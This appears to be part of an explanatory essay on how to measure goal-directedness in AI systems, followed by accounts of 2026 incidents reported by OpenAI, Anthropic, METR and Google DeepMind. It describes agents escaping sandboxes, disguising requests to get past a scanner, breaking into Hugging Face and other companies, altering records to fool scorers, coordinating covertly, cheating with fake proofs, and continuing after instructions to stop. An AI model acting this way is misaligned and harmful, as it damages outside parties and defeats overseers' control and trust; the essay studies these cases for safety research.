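The score can distinguish a lasting goal from an assigned one if one gives it the right information. Suppose that each morning a message names either the north or the south depot, equally often. One bus goes wherever the message directs it, and another always goes north. One can calculate their scores for the best-fitting goal that concerns only the depots, and for the best-fitting goal that may also depend on the message:

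| System | Goal concerns only the depots | Goal may depend on the message |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the message | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes north | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The bus that follows messages seems to have no goal unless the calculation includes the message. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about agents that follow instructions in general. The other bus has the same target whatever the message, as one would expect from a lasting goal, but this has been shown only for the messages tried. MEG describes behaviour in the situations tested, and the score can change when those situations do.

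The score also can't reliably distinguish final goals from intermediate ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. If the dispatching system could improve punctuality only by getting more money, it would score at least as high for money as for punctuality. The score is therefore useful for spotting a dangerous intermediate aim early, but not for finding out why the system has it.

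The results depend heavily on which targets one considers. If the target can be the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the top score. A broken bus stop sign, for example, would count as maximising its own flashing. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the target, so they advise against applying the measure to a language model's text. The measure can also fail to detect a target that nobody thought to test, however strongly the system pursues it.

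Their experiments used a world of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, a perfect agent's goal-directedness score fell, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

### Separating effort from ability

The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might have a poor sense of smell, or it might not be very interested in cheese. MEG gives it the same score either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

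goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, its measuring skills should allow 17 cm, and it reaches 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 of the 2 cm its skills should add over random choice, so its goal-directedness score is 75%. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 100% by making full use of them.

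The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. Measurements were typically off by about 10% of a block's height, but models could measure as often as they liked. In one of the four main tasks, the model built a tall tower from two blocks of unknown height. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. The third task was the same, except that the program sometimes changed the model's moves at random or interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of these demands.

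Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by separately testing the parts of the tasks, such as measuring one block or listing possible arrangements. They then simulated how well the model would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so. Long prompts didn't fully explain this, since the Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

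The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly general trait. The score also differed from skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers as instructed, but no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so it got a lower score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

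*GDM paper*, a forum post about the work, reported that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95% and even GPT-4 scored over 70%. These scores leave little room for improvement, so the tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. The post's author also suspected that scheming, in which a system deceives people to pursue a hidden aim, needs a different kind of goal-directedness.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard a model pursues a goal given in its prompt. They note that developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly and keep their answers short. A model that measures each block only once may therefore be putting little effort into building the towers, or it may be trying to be brief. A low score on an assigned goal could even be a sign that the model has a lasting goal. A high score doesn't rule out a lasting goal either, because a system with its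 own aims might do its assigned work very well.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

A system that fails may have been trying to do the right thing with the wrong information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model had to move through mazes one square at a time toward a goal square, on maps from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15.

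The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves in this maze went toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a preference that lasts across tasks. It could still be a habit triggered by the sight of a key, and "lasting goal" would be a good description only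 if the model took detours to get keys in many different settings.

To find out how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. Its maps showed roughly where the agent and the goal were but showed walls poorly. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one.

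Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been competent moves based on an inaccurate map. The figure calls for some caution, because with only four possible moves, some matches would happen by chance. A probe also shows only that information is present in a network, and the network may not use it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity at a single layer where the probe could read the map, the model's moves didn't change, but altering it across all layers affected the moves at some positions.

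The probe could also read part of the model's plan. It correctly predicted the model's next move 42% of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66% of the time afterward. But plans of five moves or more were easier to read before the reasoning, and even then the probe got only 7% of five-move sequences right, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance.

In all of these results, the prompt told the model which square to reach. The study is good evidence that a model can represent an assigned goal and act on it, but it doesn't show what the model would pursue without the prompt, or whether anything inside it stays the same from one assigned goal to the next.

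### Whether mistakes point in one direction

If a system had a lasting goal that conflicted with its tasks, one might expect its mistakes to be consistent. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears about misaligned AI assume "supercoherent" systems that narrowly pursue one goal, whereas people, the most intelligent creatures around, are "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, set out to measure which kind of failure is more common. They ask a model the same question many times and divide its errors into two parts:

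error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the bus company needs 362 buses. A system that always answers 372 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A system that answers 352 half the time and 372 the other half has the same squared error, all from variance, because its average is correct. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0% for the first system and 100% for the second.

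Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, though both halves were about equally accurate.

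Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

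Hägele and colleagues predict from this that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The measurements support a narrower conclusion, because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if bias² fell from 50 to 10 and variance from 50 to 30, incoherence would rise from 50% to 75%.

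Bias and variance are also poor stand-ins for having and lacking a goal. A model that has learned a false fact gives the same wrong answer every time without pursuing a goal. A system that deliberately failed a test could choose a different wrong answer each time, which would count as incoherence even though every answer served its purpose. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* complains that the paper switches between this technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* welcomes the finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion.

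Repeating one question can't reveal a lasting goal, because a lasting goal stays the same when the questions change. Sohl-Dickstein's original essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, rated a thermostat as extremely coherent, but a commenter made the related point that such simple reactions look like the steady pursuit of a goal only in a narrow set of contexts.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure bias for open-ended safety questions, because bias exists only relative to a known right answer. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, and they could measure only how much the responses varied. They also believe that their tasks rewarded what people wanted, but they worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. A dispatching system that learned to reduce complaints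 instead of delays, for example, might do so very consistently.

Variance is also easier to remove in answers than in actions. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's attempts at a question, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. A company can likewise average 30 draft schedules, but it can't send the same bus out 30 times on the same morning and average the results.

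### Whether there is a fact to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects to measuring goal-directedness, arguing that a score describes how well a model of goals fits a system rather than an objective property of the system. One of its reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat now, or to keep the cheese for later. In a maze with one piece of cheese, the mouse can make the same run with any of these goals.

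Telling assigned goals from lasting ones is a case of the same problem. "Keep the buses on time while the company asks for it" and "keep the buses on time" lead to the same behaviour until the company stops asking. Watching a system for a thousand ordinary working days would not show which goal it has, but watching it on the day the company cancels the job might. Testing a system under conditions where the goals would lead to different behaviour therefore matters more than watching it for longer. Christiano's test does this by asking for X and then for Y.

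A second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it in turn. The calculations then grow too fast to be practical. This is a limitation for AI agents that deal with people and with each other. None of the experiments above included a second agent with its own goals.

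*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also doubts that one can find goals by looking inside a system. Different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways, and part of the goal may lie outside the network. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow finds cheese only because the cheese in its world is yellow. To test whether goals can be found in a network's weights, the researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to tell from the weights which task a network had learned did no better than chance.

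That result shows how hard it is to read goals from raw weights, but it is only weak evidence against the maze study, which examined one model's activity while it worked on a task. The broader objection is also partly right, because nobody can use a score to identify a system's goal without first choosing which candidate goals and situations to test. But once people agree on those, how well each candidate predicts the system's behaviour is a matter of fact. A safety team can find out whether a system keeps rerouting buses after the company has told it to stop, even if the team doesn't know whether the system "really" wants punctual buses.

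The paper similarly recommends placing agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watching what persists as conditions change, without first deciding what their goals are. It acknowledges that people's uses of AI keep changing, so a simulation of how they use agents today may not show how the agents will behave in later uses.

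## What problem-solving systems did in 2026

In 2026, AI systems worked for days at a time on problems that people badly wanted solved. The companies running them published accounts of what happened, including cases where the systems did things nobody had asked for. These accounts are evidence about whether a system can be very good at solving problems without taking unintended actions. They are better evidence than the experiments with mazes and block towers, because those tasks are small and it hardly matters if a model fails at them.

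### Proofs

A mathematical proof seems to be the clearest example of solving a problem without acting, because the solution is a text and nothing in the world has to change for it to be correct. Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that among n points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model as general-purpose and designed to work by itself for very long periods.

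Besides the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, Genewein and colleagues list a result from OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The result proves that a solution of the equations can break down in finite time under a suitable outside force.

A finished proof is only a text, but a model that works on one for a very long time has to choose what to try, notice when that has failed and try something else. This is goal-directed behaviour, even if the only obstacles are mathematical. The proofs show that some very hard problems can be solved without acting in the world. They leave open whether the systems would have acted in the world if something there had kept them from finding a proof.

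Mathematical ability also doesn't seem to depend on access to the outside world. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, scored 95.1% on a set of Olympiad-level proof problems without internet access, as graded by human experts. As Wang's model suggested, a company can let a system direct its own work without giving it outside access, as long as the system stays inside the environment the company puts it in. When OpenAI gave the unit distance model other work, the company learned whether the model would stay inside its environment.

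### The unit distance model outside mathematics

One of these tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model given this task found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

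Its *sandbox*, the closed environment it ran in, should have prevented this. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the result. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several record-setting entries later used it.

The model got the aim of publishing from the contest instructions. A person given two conflicting instructions might also have followed the wrong one, but most people who then found publishing blocked would have taken that as a sign that they shouldn't continue. The model treated the block as another obstacle, as Soares had expected of systems that are good at long tasks.

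In another case, the model found that other systems had already solved its problem and tried to get their private solutions. When an automatic scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what the scanner was looking for and openly wrote to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Unintended steps are therefore not always hidden, and a user who read the messages could have stopped this one.

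OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept its behaviour closer to what people wanted. Some of the unwanted behaviour may have come from forgetting a rule, which from outside can look like deciding to break it. OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because each step can seem acceptable even when the result is not.

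When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones minor. In one missed case, the model had no good reason to explore other machines assigned to its user or to try to get into some that belonged to other employees, which it failed to do. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. That is encouraging, though a few weeks is a short time to look for rare behaviour.

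### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can use a particular known flaw to break into software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving secret data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, models got around controls that should have kept them off the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

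OpenAI changed its description of the cause over the following weeks. On July 21, it wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal. In August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". By September, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* said the company had first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, but now thought models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

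According to the August account, quoted in Reece (2026), the agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible, and some tried riskier things as they put in more reasoning effort. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI also found agents cheating on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, which suggests that agents did not hack simply because their task was to hack.

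The most detailed evidence about the agents' reasons comes from an outside investigation. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning that models write out as they work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

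The attack on Hugging Face began with tasks that were accidentally impossible. Agents had to get a flag by exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, but some of the flaws couldn't give anyone the flag. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could work out the flags without breaking into the software. But they expected an automatic scorer to check the record of their work and reject any flag they hadn't obtained by breaking in. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

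OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get past the supposed check and broke into another company's systems to do it.

The agents were very persistent, but they were trying to get a passing score, while OpenAI wanted to know whether they could use the flaws. When a flaw is usable, an agent can pass by using it. When it isn't, trying to pass is no longer the same as trying to find out whether the flaw can be used, just as a dispatching system that controls the complaints form can reduce complaints without reducing delays.

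The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 attackers who joined at the busiest time:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

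An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely. If the third row is roughly right, two thirds of these agents were interested in resources that would be useful for many purposes. That looks like instrumental convergence, although the agents could also use the resources right away to look for a way past the scorer.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for private data. The agent that had suggested the email accepted the veto. But no agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

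### Agents that helped one another

METR also found agents giving up their own chances of success to help others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their task but would help the rest learn about the scorer. One agent that still had a very large budget worried about ending its run early for this purpose, then agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought the scorer would disqualify it anyway, so the sacrifice was smaller than it might seem.

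Helping other agents is hard to describe as pursuing an assigned goal, because OpenAI had told each agent to complete its own task. It isn't clearly a lasting goal either. The agents had found a message board full of requests for help, which may have prompted them to help just as a user's request would have. Stronger evidence of a lasting goal would be agents helping each other in quite different settings.

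Even so, the message board weakens a reassuring feature of assigned goals, that they end with the task. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent then directed the work of hundreds of others. The project could continue without any single agent having a goal that lasted beyond its own run.

At least 20% of the agents in the sample also showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful alterations, though the ones the investigators saw were small. The agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators found only weak and rare signs that the agents aimed to deceive people, but they warn that they could have missed stronger ones. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading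 to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Anthropic's four incidents

The attack led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic counted these as three incidents and considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.)

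That search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found no other cases of similar severity. Very few of those 481 million runs would have combined a task that was going badly with an accidental route to the internet, so we can't judge how likely such behaviour is from the size of the search.

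In each incident, the task was to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. The prompt said there was no internet access, which was wrong because of a mistake in the set-up, and it didn't say which systems were off limits. The models went astray in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library that programmers install from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
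- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test shut the machine down automatically, and broke into an unrelated company's system while looking for it.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it later broke into somebody else's machine.

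In its later assessment, Anthropic said the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The other was *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

Anthropic tested for biased reasoning by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the original model had read that it had no internet access and the copies hadn't.

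In a second experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with publishing about 45% of the time either way. It gave up on publishing only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

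### Whether the models could stop

Other replays suggest that the models weren't trying to finish the task no matter what. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately 90% of the time. Once it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a model keeps going partly because it has already been going. In that respect, it resembles the rat that keeps running its old route after the water has moved.

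Opus 4.7's behavior changed with what it was told about permission. In replays of its incident, it acted on the real company's system about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was a real, long-established business hardly changed that rate, but a notice forbidding access reduced it to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator to zero.

The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. In July, Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign that newer models behaved better. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions about two times in three (1 − 0.945^20 ≈ 0.68). If the chances weren't independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is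 closer to the truth.

This model behaved very differently when Anthropic changed the instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where the target had just disappeared, it quit every time within four turns. This is strong evidence against an overriding drive to find the secret, at least in this model. It also suggests that giving agents a way to quit is an easy precaution when a task may turn out to be impossible.

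Anthropic found no evidence in any of the incidents of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. It also corrected its July account, which had accepted the models' statements that they thought everything was simulated. "We should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed," it wrote. The same caution applies to the finding about goals, since much of the evidence for it also comes from what the models wrote. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently.

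### Testing newer models

Anthropic then built simulations of these situations and ran several models in them. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted systems. In another, a model doing ordinary programming work couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox. These are the shares of runs in which three of the models misbehaved:

| Model | Did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox |
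|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 (newer) | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 (newer) | 33% | 0% |

The percentages for the hacking exercise are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did severe harm only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. The comparison between models is more informative. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in the set but misbehaved much less than Mythos 5, so greater ability didn't lead to more misbehaviour.

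Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its regular models carried it out. But researchers had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encourage reward hacking, and this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Anthropic made the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. The result suggests that the willingness came from training.

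### A simulated mathematics conference

Mathematics isn't always a harmless domain. In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind had 100 agents work together on 71 problems in a simulated scientific conference. The agents all used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the same core instructions, but had different mathematical specialities, tbreak reports.

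The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a fault in the proof-checking program that let it accept fake proofs. The conference automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good methods found the fakes. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, some agents decided to cheat after their genuine proofs kept losing out to fake ones. Another agent filed formal complaints, which nobody was reading while the experiment ran, and refused to prove anything more until the organisers restored the integrity of the conference. A third denounced the cheating on the public message board.

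The 14% figure understates how common cheating was among agents that had the opportunity. Paglieri and colleagues found that 62 of the 100 agents never learned about the fault. If all 14 agents that cheated were among the other 38, then more than a third of the agents that knew about the fault cheated.

Since the agents shared a model, differences in ability can't explain why some cheated and others objected. Small differences in what each agent read and did must have mattered a great deal. The agent that boycotted stopped doing its assigned task for the sake of something it treated as more important. Byrnes had suggested that an AI could want both to succeed and to act with integrity, and this agent behaved as if it did. But nobody had assigned the boycott, and a company might not want its dispatching software to start one.

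### Rival readings

The unit distance model is a striking case for people who think that solving hard problems already is pursuing ends. The persistence that made it useful for long, difficult work also got it out of its sandbox, while earlier models gave up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), called the attack "exactly what has been predicted", and on more levels than he had expected. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

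The cases support the prediction that capable agents will find ways around obstacles their developers meant to be final. They give much less support to the stronger prediction that people won't be able to change such agents' aims. Anthropic's models often stopped when given a clear instruction or a way to quit. In Christiano's terms, this is the weaker kind of wanting, which depends on the prompt, although the prompt evidently has to be clear and recent.

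Fortune (2026) reported a milder view from experts soon after the attack. They considered it far from the misbehaviour that worries safety researchers most, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test and the models weren't pursuing a goal of their own choosing. That was a fair description of what people knew in July, but METR's later findings about agents sacrificing their own tasks make it less complete. A plan can also do harm when somebody else supplied the goal, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

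People also disagree about how far to trust the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions in scope, but OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Some critics said that a company shouldn't get credit for an independent investigation on these terms. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. The more serious limitation is that they didn't study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

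People who think ability and the pursuit of ends are separate can point to Mythos 5.1 and the version of Opus 4.8 that had learned to reward hack. In both comparisons, training changed the models' tendencies without a matching change in their abilities. This is good evidence that developers can make a capable agent less reckless. It is weaker evidence that a system could have the ability without any such tendency, since even the newer models did severe harm in about a third of the hacking simulations.

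The best support for the view that problem-solving ability and goal-directed action occur together in practice is a decision Anthropic made about Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions, one of which practised on some impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. People wanted a model that got on with the job, though nobody wanted a reckless one, and employees found the version without this training much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the training made the model lazier, so Anthropic chose the version without it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the training was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour, and that the training wasn't particularly to blame for laziness.

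None of these cases can show whether the same problems could have been solved without an agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all built their systems to take many steps toward a result, and most of the break-ins happened during tests in which the systems were instructed to break into something. No system in these accounts resembled the disinterested predictor that Bengio and colleagues proposed. A fair test would be to give such a predictor the unit distance problem, have people or simple software choose what to ask it next, and see how much progress it made.
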